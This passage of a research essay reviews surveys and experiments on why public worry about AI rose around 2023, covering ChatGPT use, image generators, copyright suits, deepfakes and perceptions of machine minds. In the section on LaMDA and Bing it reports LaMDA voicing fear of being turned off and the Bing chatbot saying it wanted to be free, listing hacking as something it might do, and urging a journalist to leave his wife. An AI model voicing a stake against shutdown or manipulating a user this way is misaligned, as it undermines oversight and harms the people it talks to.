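The discussion became more critical over the two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues conclude that this happened mainly because sceptics joined in, and that the early enthusiasts did not change their minds. For example, if 40 of the first 100 people in a discussion are positive and only 20 of the next 100 are, the positive share falls from 40% to 30% without anyone changing their mind.

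If that is what happened, two months of trying ChatGPT did little to frighten its first users. But the evidence is indirect. The researchers found that the later people first tweeted about ChatGPT, the less positive their tweets were on average. This would also happen if everyone became gloomier in January, because latecomers' averages include only January tweets, while early users' averages also include December ones. The pattern across occupations supports the researchers' interpretation, because many latecomers had writing jobs and people with writing jobs were more sceptical. Following the early users' tweets from week to week would be a better test.

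A tweet about ChatGPT also doesn't show that its author had used it. The tweets are better evidence of how much people discussed ChatGPT. The image generators were also open to the public, but people discussed them much less, possibly because writing is part of many more jobs than drawing is.

### An experiment with and without ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports a randomised experiment, run in Britain in late July 2023, on the effect of using ChatGPT. The researchers preregistered their predictions that people who used ChatGPT would become more afraid of losing their jobs and more negative about AI.

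YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age adults. The researchers encouraged 504 of them to use ChatGPT for three work tasks and told the other 537 not to use it. Everyone improved a harsh, badly spelled email about a workplace dispute, then judged how persuasive two opposing texts on universal basic income were, then answered questions about a difficult passage from a law school admission test. The top tenth of each group earned a bonus. The survey typically took 28 minutes.

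Afterwards, everyone answered the same questions about AI. The job questions asked what was likely to happen in the next five years.

| Statement | Agreed, without ChatGPT | Agreed, with ChatGPT | Difference in points (95% margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I will lose my job because I'm not good enough with technology, or to someone who is better with it | 9.2% | 9.4% | +0.2 (3.5) |
| AI, software or a robot will replace my job | 19.1% | 16.4% | −2.7 (4.7) |
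| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | 70.5% | +8.8 (5.7) |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | 56.4% | +7.5 (6.1) |
| The government should limit some uses of AI | 66.6% | 58.3% | −8.3 (5.9) |
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | 38.6% | −10.2 (6.1) |

People who had used ChatGPT were no more worried about their jobs, and they were ten percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in a thousand experiments, so it is convincing even though asking six questions raised the odds of a false positive. The researchers had predicted the opposite, so they probably did not steer the analysis towards this result.

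People without a university degree may have become more anxious, although the average doesn't show it. Among them, the share who expected to lose their job because they lacked technological skill, or to someone with more of it, was 6% without ChatGPT and 14% with it. Only about 210 people in the experiment had no degree, so the result needs to be replicated, but it makes sense. Someone who sees how much faster the work goes with ChatGPT may reasonably worry about being replaced by a colleague who uses it better.

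It is less clear why using ChatGPT made people calmer about AI in general. Most users rated it as useful, and they may simply have liked it. They also became more supportive of government retraining schemes. Haslberger and colleagues think users expected to gain from AI themselves but realised that others might lose. They proposed this explanation after their predictions failed, so the experiment doesn't test it.

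Another possibility is that users had seen what ChatGPT couldn't do. At the end of the survey, people described in their own words what mattered most about AI and jobs. Those who had used ChatGPT wrote slightly more about the limits of current AI and slightly less about job losses. But each shift was only just over one percentage point, so it probably can't explain a ten-point fall in fear for humanity.

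### Who was missing from the experiment

The researchers could not build ChatGPT into the survey at the time, so they recruited only people who already had an account. When YouGov screened 34,211 people that spring, only 5,350 had one. The sample was also about two thirds male, and nearly four fifths had a degree.

Many account holders were hardly experts, though. Only 30% used ChatGPT at least once a week, and 23% said they never used it. When the researchers left out frequent users, people in the ChatGPT group were still ten points less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity.

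This doesn't solve the problem of who signs up in the first place. Someone disturbed by the idea of ChatGPT would probably not have opened an account, and might have reacted badly if asked to use it. The researchers argue that their estimates are probably too low, because even the comparison group knew something about ChatGPT and complete beginners would feel any "wow" effect more strongly. That seems right if beginners are pleasantly surprised, but those who are shocked by how good it is could move the other way.

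People also gave their opinions straight after AI had helped them with half an hour of tedious work, perhaps earning them a bonus. They may have felt grateful only briefly and returned to their old views within days. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) also warns that the results reflect a time when few workplaces had adopted such tools, and that fear for one's own job may rise as AI becomes more powerful.

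### Does the calm last?

A Danish survey covers a much longer period. Researchers asked the same 5,899 people in 2022 and 2024 whether the benefits of using AI in health care outweigh the risks. The first round took place in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and 20% of the participants had used ChatGPT by 2024.

Using ChatGPT made the most difference among people who had been unsure. In this group, 29% of those who later used it came to see mainly benefits, compared with 14% of those who didn't. After adjusting for age, sex, education and diabetes, and weighting the sample to resemble the wider population, the researchers estimated that users had about three times the odds of non-users of switching from "don't know" to "benefits".

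Using ChatGPT didn't clearly make people who already had an opinion in 2022 more positive or more negative, although it made them less likely to become unsure. So trying ChatGPT seems to have helped people form an opinion, usually a favourable one, but there is no sign that it reassured people who already thought AI was risky.

Meanwhile the participants as a whole became more sceptical. The share who saw mainly benefits fell from 40% to 35%, and the share who saw mainly risks rose from 3.3% to 6.7%. The decline was milder among people who had used ChatGPT, as one would expect if using it calms people while something else worries the public.

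However, the Danish study did not randomly assign people to use ChatGPT, and those who later used it already differed from the other participants. In 2022, 62% of future users saw mainly benefits in medical AI, compared with 35% of everyone else. Future users were also younger and better educated, and may have read different things about AI in the meantime. The participants were mostly in their sixties and about half had diabetes, because the survey grew out of research on that disease. The survey also asked only about health care, where people often feel both hope and fear about AI.

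An American experiment from February 2023 gives a reason to doubt that experience changes general opinions much. Researchers offered paid tasks to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, and told each worker that either an algorithm or a member of staff had chosen their task. Some were told they had got the better-paid job they wanted, and others that they hadn't. About 1,500 later completed a survey on whether algorithms should make public decisions, such as where police patrol and who gets parole.

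Having an algorithm as a boss made no measurable difference to these opinions, even among workers it had turned down for the better job, though workers did put less effort into the work. But workers who had read favourable comments about AI by experts as part of the task became more supportive of using it in public policy, and this effect was still there four to seven days later. Being managed by an algorithm differs from using a chatbot, but in this case reading about AI changed opinions more than personal experience did.

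Later studies also suggest that people judge the tool they are using separately from AI as a whole. In *Safety Nudges* (2026), researchers showed people warnings about risks while they used a chatbot. Participants came to see its answers as less consistently correct, but their overall trust in chatbots barely changed. In *ChatGPT-5 in Secondary Education*, Sivenas (2025) studied pupils who used a chatbot in class and found almost no relationship between how much they liked AI and how anxious they were about it. The pupils worried more about AI replacing jobs than about learning to use it.

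Surveys that compare users with non-users are harder to interpret. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), most users were positive about the technology's impact and most non-users were negative. Using AI may have made people more positive, but people who dislike it also have a reason not to use it. Only 6.5% of the sample were non-users, so they were an unusual group by then.

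There is some disagreement about heavy users. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, argues that for workers who use AI a lot, "familiarity does not breed comfort", because it makes them more aware of the risk to their own jobs. If so, the calm seen after half an hour of use in the British experiment could fade over years of daily use.

### Users and everyone else

Even if using ChatGPT had frightened people, too few had used it for that to explain the whole rise in concern in 2023. In YouGov's British survey that spring, 82% of people had never used it. If the same was true in the United States, 18% of Americans had used it. Pew had found 38% of Americans more concerned than excited before the rise, so at most 62% of the new users could have switched to being more concerned. If all of them had switched, the national figure would have risen by 11 points (62% of 18%), but it rose by 14.

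More people had probably tried ChatGPT by August, when Pew next asked. If the share had doubled to 36%, nearly two thirds of the users who weren't already concerned would have had to become concerned. That is possible, but the British experiment found that use reduces concern. Use was far from universal even at the end of the year. In Germany, GESIS's *Digital Technologies and Sampling* (2025) puts the share who had ever tried ChatGPT at under 48%. Its sample included many people recruited through adverts on Facebook and Instagram, who used ChatGPT more than the others did.

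ChatGPT users could become less worried without a noticeable change in national polls. If 18% of the public had used ChatGPT and use made them ten percentage points less likely to be worried, the national figure would fall by only about two points. A moderate rise in worry among everyone else would easily hide that drop.

So trying ChatGPT probably isn't what made people worried, but the fact that they could try it may still have mattered. Users showed friends the results, which hardly anyone could do with GPT-3, and posted them online. Journalists could test it for themselves, and schools had to decide what to do about homework. Someone who never opened ChatGPT would have heard from all of these people that a machine could now write, without getting whatever reassurance comes from using it.

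On this account, using AI gets people talking about it but makes the users themselves less worried. This explanation fits the British and Danish results, but none of these studies measured what non-users heard from users. It is also possible that use hardly mattered, and that the public warnings of 2023 would have worried people just as much if ChatGPT had remained available only through a waiting list.

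A survey that followed the same people from before their first use could help separate these explanations, if it also recorded whether their friends and family used ChatGPT. If trying it causes worry, concern should rise soon after people first use it, whereas if conversation causes worry, the rise should be largest among non-users who know many users. A better test would be an experiment in which researchers picked households where nobody had used a chatbot, gave one randomly chosen person in some of them free access, and then questioned the other members as well.

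Another test would be to look at countries where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT but newspapers wrote about it. If concern rose as much there as elsewhere, local use can't have been essential, even indirectly through users telling other people about it. *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, an ongoing project by Haslberger, Gingrich and Emmenegger, two of whom worked on the British experiment, examines how people weigh expert forecasts against their own encounters with AI. It is about views on social policy rather than fear of AI, but it could show whether a good experience with a chatbot makes people less likely to believe an expert who tells them to worry.

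## Image generators and worry about art, copyright and fakes

The image generators released to the public in 2022, before ChatGPT, made many artists furious. They objected that companies had used their work without asking, and they feared losing commissions to programs that could imitate them. Few of them talked about machines taking over the world. Other people worried about fake photographs. Perhaps the image generators did raise concern, but of a kind that general survey questions about AI don't measure well.

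### From a prompt to a picture

Most image generators of 2022 were diffusion models. To train one, engineers collect a huge number of pictures with captions. They take a picture, say of a lighthouse, and mix it with random static like the snow on an old television:

$$x = \sqrt{a}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a}\,\varepsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the picture and $\varepsilon$ is the static. The lighthouse is almost clear when $a$ is close to 1, and the mixture is almost all static when $a$ is close to 0. A neural network receives the mixture and the caption and estimates the static. Training reduces its errors over an enormous number of examples.

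To make a new picture, the program starts from pure static and uses the user's prompt as the caption. The network estimates which part is static, the program removes a little of it, and the two steps repeat a few dozen times. A picture gradually appears, even though there was none under the static to begin with. At each step, most programs also make a second estimate without the prompt and exaggerate the difference between the two estimates, which makes the picture fit the prompt more closely.

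The captions often included artists' names, so the network learned what particular artists' pictures look like. Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, became one of the artists most often named in prompts. An artist could search the training data for her own paintings, then type her name into a program and get imitations of her work. This gave artists a personal reason to object, which few people had with Deep Blue or AlphaFold.

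### The artists' protest

The small company Midjourney opened its image generator, also called Midjourney, to the public in July 2022, and Stable Diffusion followed in August. At the end of August, Jason Allen won first prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he made using Midjourney. He had named the program on his entry, but the judges later said they hadn't known AI was involved. The $300 prize made news around the world, and many artists called the entry cheating.

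In December, AI pictures began to appear among the featured work on ArtStation, a website where illustrators and game designers show their portfolios. Many artists protested by posting the same image, a crossed-out "AI". ArtStation then let artists use a tag to tell AI companies not to use their work, but many thought the companies should have to ask permission first.

Pew was polling Americans about AI that same week, and found them hardly more concerned than a year earlier.

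### Where the lawsuits stand

In January 2023 three artists, Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued Stability AI, Midjourney and the art website DeviantArt. According to Knowing Machines' *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the artists complained that the companies had trained their models on billions of images from the internet without permission, and that the models could produce work "in the style" of particular artists. Getty Images, which licenses photographs to publishers, sued Stability AI in London the same month and in the United States in February.

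Almost four years later, neither case has settled whether a company needs permission to train on someone's pictures. In the artists' case, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the claims in October 2023 but let the artists revise them, and in August 2024 he allowed the main ones to proceed. According to JIPEL, a New York University law journal, two of the artists' theories depend on whether the model contains their works in some form. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) gives 29 September 2027 as the date of the next big hearing, and there is no trial date yet.

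Britain's High Court held in November 2025 that Stable Diffusion does not contain or store copies of the pictures it was trained on, as BananaIP's *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion* explains. The model's first version was a file of a few gigabytes, and its training data included around two billion pictures. That leaves about two bytes per picture, far too little to store them all, although the model can closely reproduce some pictures that appeared in the data many times.

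The High Court did not rule on training because Getty dropped that claim at the end of the trial. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* attributes the withdrawal to a lack of evidence that any of the copying happened in Britain. Getty won only a narrow point about its watermark, which appeared on some generated pictures. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* previews Getty's appeal on copyright, due to begin in late 2026. Getty's American case is set for trial in January 2028, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Thompson sets scheduling order in Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025).

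Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have since sued Midjourney. *Midjourney Fights Uphill To Trim Studios' AI Infringement Suit* (Clough, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge was inclined to let the studios argue that Midjourney encouraged users to make infringing pictures. In the largest settlement so far, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to the copyright holders of books it had downloaded from pirate libraries (National Law Review, *AI vs. Authors Update*, 2026).

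These copyright cases may have affected which worries about AI the public heard. A court can decide whether a company owes an artist money, and reporters covering the case will mostly interview copyright lawyers. Someone could follow it for years and learn a lot about licensing without reading about AI escaping human control.

### Fake pictures

Far more people have reason to worry about fakes than about copyright, since anyone with a photograph online could be a victim. The word "deepfake", meaning a realistic AI-made fake of a real person, dates from 2017, when a Reddit user was putting celebrities' faces into pornographic videos. In 2019 a Pew survey found that most Americans thought altered videos and images caused a great deal of confusion about current events. People were already worried about fakes before 2022, when making a convincing one began to take much less skill.

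The first famous fakes from the new generators came in March 2023, when people used Midjourney to make pictures of Donald Trump being arrested and Pope Francis in a white puffer coat. Many people thought the picture of the Pope was a real photograph. In May, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down American share prices.

The image generators' three best-known fakes appeared between Pew's polls of December 2022 and August 2023, so the generators may have contributed to the rise in concern usually attributed to ChatGPT. They seem to have raised little concern partly because the December poll came before those fakes.

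Lawmakers have mostly responded to specific harms. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 made it a crime to share intimate fakes of someone without consent. After sexual fakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X in January 2024, support for similar laws grew in the United States. In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which makes sharing such images a crime and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid complaint.

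These laws fit the views Americans expressed in a poll just before the Trump and Pope pictures appeared. Public First, a British polling company, surveyed 2,052 Americans on 8–19 March 2023. In the survey, 72% thought people should not be allowed to make pornographic images of real people with AI, almost as many as the 74% who would ban asking an AI how to build a bomb. The poll doesn't show how many had worried about such images before being asked.

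### Who had heard of the image generators

Most of the people in Public First's survey had probably never heard of the programs that could make such images.

| System | Had heard of it | Had used it, among those who had heard of it | Had used it, among everyone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 32% | 33% | about 10% |
| DALL·E | 5% | 60% | about 3% |
| Stable Diffusion | 3% | 65% | about 2% |
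| Midjourney | 3% | 49% | about 1.5% |

The figures on use of the image generators are rough because only 62 to 105 people had heard of each one. The awareness figures may be too high. In an earlier question, about 12% of respondents claimed to have heard of "Panagosha", which seems to be a word Public First made up to catch people who exaggerate what they know.

Many people had surely seen AI pictures, though, without knowing which program made them. When Monmouth asked in January about ChatGPT or similar systems, nearly twice as many people had heard of them as recognised the name ChatGPT in March. A broader question about image generators might also have produced a much higher figure.

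If awareness was this low, Pew could easily have missed a strong reaction. Suppose 6% of Americans had heard of at least one of the three image generators by December 2022, and all those who weren't already more concerned than excited became so. The national figure would have risen by less than four points, close to the smallest change the polls could detect. If a quarter of them had changed their minds, it would have risen by about one point, which is what Pew found.

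### What illustrators objected to

In *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter*, Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues (2023) examined how sentiment toward generative AI varied by occupation. They collected about 3 million English tweets mentioning image generators, chatbots and other generative AI tools, posted between January 2019 and March 2023. They inferred users' jobs from their profiles and used a language model to score each tweet from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). Because people in some jobs tweet more negatively than others in general, the researchers also compared these scores with those of each group's ordinary tweets.

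People in most of the 30 occupations were more positive about generative AI than they usually were on Twitter. Illustrators were the most negative by a wide margin, and artists, writers and streamers also stood out as negative. Unhappy illustrators and artists tweeted about copyright more than any other topic, and one Twitter user accused Stable Diffusion's makers of relying on "art theft".

This anger did not clearly spread to AI in general. Miyazaki and colleagues compared what people tweeted about AI in the 60 days before and after they first mentioned a generative AI tool. The overall tone did not change. Illustrators started out much less positive than everyone else but became more positive at first, perhaps because the pictures impressed them. This increase could easily be due to chance, because the researchers tested each occupation separately, with only 100 accounts in each.

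The study is good evidence that illustrators had a complaint of their own. But they are such a small part of the population that the national figure would barely have moved even if all of them had told Pew they were more concerned than excited.

### Why ChatGPT drew a bigger response

In Miyazaki and colleagues' data, ChatGPT got about 1.75 million tweets in under four months, or roughly 15,000 a day, while Stable Diffusion got 230,000 in seven months, or about 1,100 a day. Rauchfleisch and colleagues, who studied tweets about ChatGPT, suggest three reasons why OpenAI's earlier DALL·E drew less public discussion. Their study was not designed to test these reasons, but there is other evidence on each.

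One possible explanation is that more jobs involve producing text than images. This fits what happened on Twitter, where designers and photographers paid special attention to image generators while people in many other jobs were interested in a range of tools. It also fits the rise in job worries that Gallup found in 2023 among college-educated workers, many of whom write for a living.

But the importance of text explains people's attention better than it explains their worry. Miyazaki and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between a job's exposure to AI and positive tweets on one measure of exposure, and no clear relationship on another. If people had worried because AI could do their work, those in the most exposed jobs should have been the most negative. The illustrators' anger seems to have come from how companies got their training data as well as from what the programs could do.

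Rauchfleisch and colleagues also argue that people find it harder to tell AI text from human text than AI pictures from human ones, which makes text generators seem more powerful. They cite no evidence for this, though it was plausible in 2022, when AI pictures often had mangled hands and nonsense lettering. But the judges in Colorado didn't spot the AI picture, and by March 2023 the picture of the Pope in a coat was fooling people all over the internet. Twitter users also don't seem to have talked much about being fooled. Among the occupations that Miyazaki and colleagues examined for complaints, only streamers notably mentioned fakes.

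Their remaining reason is that Microsoft invested heavily in OpenAI and built its technology into popular products. This probably doesn't explain the initial response, because the number of people tweeting about AI began to climb in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT came out. Microsoft announced its multibillion-dollar investment in late January 2023 and its Bing chatbot in February, after the last tweets in Rauchfleisch and colleagues' data. Microsoft had also announced in October 2022 that it would add DALL·E 2 to its own products, which caused no comparable excitement. Microsoft's backing may have helped keep ChatGPT in the news later in 2023, when concern was rising.

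Access doesn't explain much of the difference either. Anyone with a web browser could use Craiyon, a free imitation of DALL·E, from the spring of 2022. People shared its strange, smudged pictures as jokes, but Miyazaki and colleagues' data include only about 34,000 tweets about it.

### Whether one worry crowds out another

The image generators might also have limited concern that AI could end humanity, because people already angry about stolen art or fake nudes may have little attention left for it.

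Researchers have mostly studied the opposite possibility, that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI is causing now, because critics of those warnings make this complaint. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Three groups read five news headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

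In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, as intended. They also raised ratings of its ability to cause present harms by 0.18 points, rather than distracting people from those harms. In the third experiment, the increase was smaller, at 0.12 points, and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

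One sign of distraction appeared in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that warnings about extinction don't consistently reduce concern about present harms. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and treats the result as an example of a general rule that worries about AI add to one another.

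The result doesn't show whether worry about art or fakes reduces existential concern. Participants thought present harms were much more likely than existential ones, and a strong, familiar worry might crowd out a weaker one even if the reverse doesn't happen. One group in Hoes and Gilardi's study could help answer this because it read only about present harms. In their article, they chart how this group rated existential risks in the third experiment, but they don't report a test of whether the headlines lowered those ratings. They have published their data, so someone else could run that test.

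Even a clear answer would miss one way that displacement could happen, because the experimenters chose what everyone read and then asked about every kind of risk, so no topic had to compete for attention. A newspaper editor with room for one AI story has to choose between a copyright lawsuit and a warning about extinction. If editors keep choosing the lawsuit for months, readers may not worry about extinction because they never hear about it.

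Monmouth's polls make it unlikely that arguments about art strongly displaced worry about existential risk. Monmouth found more of that worry in late January 2023, days after the artists and Getty had sued, than in 2015, before any of these image generators existed. It might have risen even further without the arguments about art.

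## Fluent language and the impression of a mind

The image generators of 2022 angered illustrators, but people could not converse with them. ChatGPT replies in the first person, apologises for mistakes and keeps track of a conversation, so people who talk to it may feel that it has a mind and could make plans. If this impression is what worried people in 2023, it would explain why they stayed calm about Deep Blue, AlphaFold and Stable Diffusion, none of which could hold a conversation.

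This explanation holds only if fluent language makes people think a machine has a mind, they then attribute intentions to that mind, and those intentions worry them.

### Thinking and feeling

Psychologists who study mind perception usually find that people judge minds along two dimensions. Experience is the capacity to feel, for example, pain, pleasure or fear. Agency is the capacity to reason, plan and act. Most people would say a newborn has plenty of experience and very little agency.

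Agency should matter more than the capacity to feel in judging whether a machine is a threat. A machine that could suffer but couldn't plan or act would at worst be a victim, while one that could pursue its own goals might harm people even if it felt nothing.

In the summer of 2024, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming asked 410 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of various mental states (*The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, 2025). On a scale from 1 to 100, the average was 59 for abilities like reasoning and planning and 12 for feelings like fear and pleasure.

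They also asked whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences, and 57% allowed at least some possibility, meaning they answered above 1. Half of the participants answered 6 or less. In an earlier survey by Colombatto and Fleming, 67% allowed some possibility. The later participants also did another task, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign that another year of chatbots convinced more people.

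Conversation does seem to have some effect. Colombatto and colleagues cite an experiment in which just three answers from a language model led people to attribute more mental capacities to it. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which self-reflection and emotion in a chatbot's replies did more than apparent knowledge to make it seem conscious, although a cue that persuaded some people could make others more sceptical.

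Americans who were more familiar with AI attributed more consciousness to language models, according to a review in *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals*. This complicates the idea that the impression of a mind makes people worry about AI, because people who use chatbots tend to be less worried than people who don't.

### LaMDA and Bing

In June 2022, Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, told *The Washington Post* that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, or able to feel. He published conversations in which LaMDA described a deep fear of being turned off. Google and most scientists rejected the claim, and Google later fired him.

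Early in the conversation, Lemoine told LaMDA that he assumed it would like more people at Google to know it was sentient. A language model continues the text it is given, so a conversation that begins this way will probably go on to discuss feelings, whether or not the model has any.

The LaMDA affair made news around the world. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* credits it with alerting the public to the possibility of living with sentient AIs in the near future. But concern about AI hardly changed between Pew's polls of November 2021, before the affair, and December 2022, about six months after it. If LaMDA frightened many people, most of them had calmed down by the second poll.

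Perhaps people were never frightened, because Lemoine's claim was mostly about whether LaMDA had experiences. He wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, which is a reason to feel sorry for a machine rather than to fear it.

The chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023 seemed much more threatening. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, talked to it for two hours and asked about its "shadow self", the part of themselves that people hide. The chatbot replied that it wanted to be free and alive, and listed destructive things it might do, such as hacking into computers. Later it told Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. He wrote that the conversation unsettled him so much that he had trouble sleeping. Microsoft soon limited the length of conversations.

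If people worry when an AI appears to have intentions, this episode should have worried them. Pew's measure of concern did rise during the same period, but GPT-4 was released and researchers published open letters in that period too, so the episode may not explain the rise.

YouGov also asked specifically about AI that generates text, and the share of Americans calling it bad for society didn't rise between January and May 2023. If the Bing chatbot had frightened much of the public, they should have turned against this kind of AI. Many people may not have heard about Roose's conversation, or may have taken it as a strange story about one faulty product.

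Awareness of chatbots was growing. In *Perceptions of artificial intelligence system's aptitude to judge morality and competence*, 30% of participants reported knowing of systems like ChatGPT in January 2023, and 73% did in April. The figure was 62.5% in a further study in May and June, so differences between the samples probably account for part of the change. Awareness figures also don't distinguish people who had read about Bing from people who had heard about ChatGPT at work, and counts of web searches would measure curiosity rather than fear.

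### What the AIMS survey measured

The best evidence that Americans saw more mind in AI as they became more worried comes from the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey. The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, surveyed 1,232 adults in November and December 2021 and another 1,169 in April and May 2023. Both samples were designed to represent the country.

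AIMS asked people how far existing AIs had mental capacities such as thinking analytically and having feelings, and how strongly they agreed that AI might cause harm. In 2021, 51% thought AI might harm them personally, 69% thought it might harm people in the United States, and 65% thought it might harm future generations, according to Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*.

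Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) report in *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* that perceived threat and perceived mind both rose significantly by 2023. The rise in perceived mind was mainly a stronger belief that current AIs can think analytically. This fits the idea that agency is what worries people, since analytical thinking, unlike feelings, is part of agency.

But most opinions stayed much the same, with only nine of the 93 comparisons between the two years showing a significant change. The researchers used a stricter threshold than usual because they made so many comparisons. With samples of this size, a change had to be at least about 0.12 standard deviations to count as significant. Judging by how much answers varied in a later wave, perceived threat therefore rose by at least 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, and perceived mind by at least 2.7 points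 out of 100.

The first AIMS wave took place before the LaMDA affair, ChatGPT, the Bing episode and GPT-4, and the second took place after all four, so the survey can't show which of them mattered. People also reported reading and watching more about AI in 2023. What they read and watched may have made them both see more mind in AI and feel more afraid, without either change causing the other.

*Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) describes a late 2024 wave of the AIMS survey with 1,099 new participants. In that wave, 17% believed that sentient AI already existed and 38% weren't sure. AI researchers were far more sceptical. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), 254 researchers gave an average 5% chance that AI capable of suffering existed in 2024, and at least half gave a chance of zero.

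Support for banning the development of sentient AI rose from 58% in 2021 to 62% in 2023 and 66% in 2024. This eight-point increase is unlikely to be sampling error. However, some supporters may want a ban for the AI's sake, because they think it would be wrong to create something that can suffer. AIMS groups this question with measures of moral concern for AI.

### Experiments with human-like machines

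Surveys can't show whether seeing a mind in AI causes fear, so Pauketat, Shank and colleagues ran four experiments with 2,702 Americans. Participants read about Corion, a fictional AI assistant. Some descriptions presented Corion as autonomous, able to turn itself on and change its own goals. Others presented it as sentient, with moods and physical sensations. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be.

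The table gives the effect of each description on perceived harm, in standard deviations. The figures for the last two experiments are calculated from the published test results.

| Experiment | Participants | Autonomous Corion | Sentient Corion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 254 | +0.28 | Not tested |
| 2 | 256 | Not tested | +0.32 |
| 3 | 741 | +0.24 | No clear effect |
| 4 | 1,451 | +0.11 | No clear effect |

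Sentience did much more than autonomy to convince people that Corion had a mind, but it made AI seem more harmful only once, while autonomy did so every time. So the little fear people felt came mostly from Corion's apparent independence, and the impression of a mind was not frightening in itself.

The exception in the second experiment may support this too. People who read that Corion could feel also assumed it was much more autonomous, although the description didn't mention autonomy. When the later experiments described autonomy separately, sentience no longer had a clear effect on perceived harm.

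The effect of autonomy was small, though, averaging about 0.16 standard deviations when weighted by number of participants. That is roughly the difference between the effects of hopeful and alarming sentences in Bingaman and colleagues' framing experiment. The effect was also smallest in the largest experiment, and autonomy never increased support for banning advanced AI. Participants also never talked to Corion, and a description of a machine that "acts completely independently from others in the world" is a much stronger hint of agency than a well-written email from ChatGPT.

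Human-like wording on its own seems to have even less effect. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave Americans articles about language models or about systems that recommend films and products. One version of an article referred to how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to the mechanisms behind them. A separate group read articles about catastrophic dangers from AI. The 815 people in the analysis answered questions before and after reading.

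The articles about danger clearly made people see AI's effect on society as more negative. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if this change was real than if it wasn't. The articles also reduced people's confidence in safety testing. But human-like wording made no substantial difference. With both kinds of technology combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including worry about humans losing control of AI.

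That result on loss of control is less reassuring than it looks. The evidence was inconclusive for articles about language models alone. Even the articles about catastrophe didn't clearly increase worry about losing control, so the measure may have been insensitive, perhaps because the questions asked before and after were different.

There was also some evidence that people who read about catastrophe then described a chatbot in more human terms. If so, seeing a mind in AI may be a result of fear as well as a cause of it. This could explain part of the joint rise that AIMS found in 2023.

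Colombatto, Pauketat and Hou all recruited their participants through Prolific, whose users are unusually familiar with AI. In the 2024 AIMS survey, 64% of a Prolific sample had conversed with an AI or robot, compared with 29% of the usual representative sample. The Prolific users also felt less threatened by AI. Human-like language may make a bigger impression on people who have never talked to a chatbot.

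### Trusting an assistant while fearing AI

There is plenty of evidence that people trust machines more when they seem human. Colombatto and colleagues review studies in which people trusted a self-driving car more if it had a name, a gender and a voice, none of which affects how well it drives. People were also slower to lose trust in a human-like machine after seeing it make a mistake.

But trust depends on which mental qualities people see in an AI. In a study by Colombatto and colleagues, participants guessed which of two countries had more people, saw an answer they believed came from ChatGPT, and could then change their own. They took its advice much more often if they considered ChatGPT more intelligent, and slightly less often if they credited it with more feelings. However, people who saw it as more conscious were more likely to say they trusted its advice in general.

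Someone can trust their own assistant and still fear AI in general, just as people can like their doctor and distrust the health system. The Corion experiments offer some support for this. Describing Corion as autonomous made people see AI as more harmful, but also made them more inclined to think AIs deserve respect.

The British experiment, in which using ChatGPT made people less likely to see AI as a threat to humanity, is a better test of how conversation affects fear of AI. If fluent conversation made people more afraid of AI even as they grew fond of their own assistant, the experiment should have found an increase in perceived threat. But participants used ChatGPT for routine work tasks, and people who spent two hours asking a chatbot about its secret desires might react differently.

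In a supplement to the 2023 AIMS survey, *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found that people who trusted AI companies and AI technologies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. The survey can't show whether trust made them less cautious or whether people who weren't worried to begin with found it easier to trust.

On balance, the data support the objection for ordinary fluent conversation, which seems to reassure people more than it frightens them. A narrower version of the explanation is more plausible, in which people worry when a machine seems to want something and seems able to act on it.

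### Two talking machines that caused little alarm

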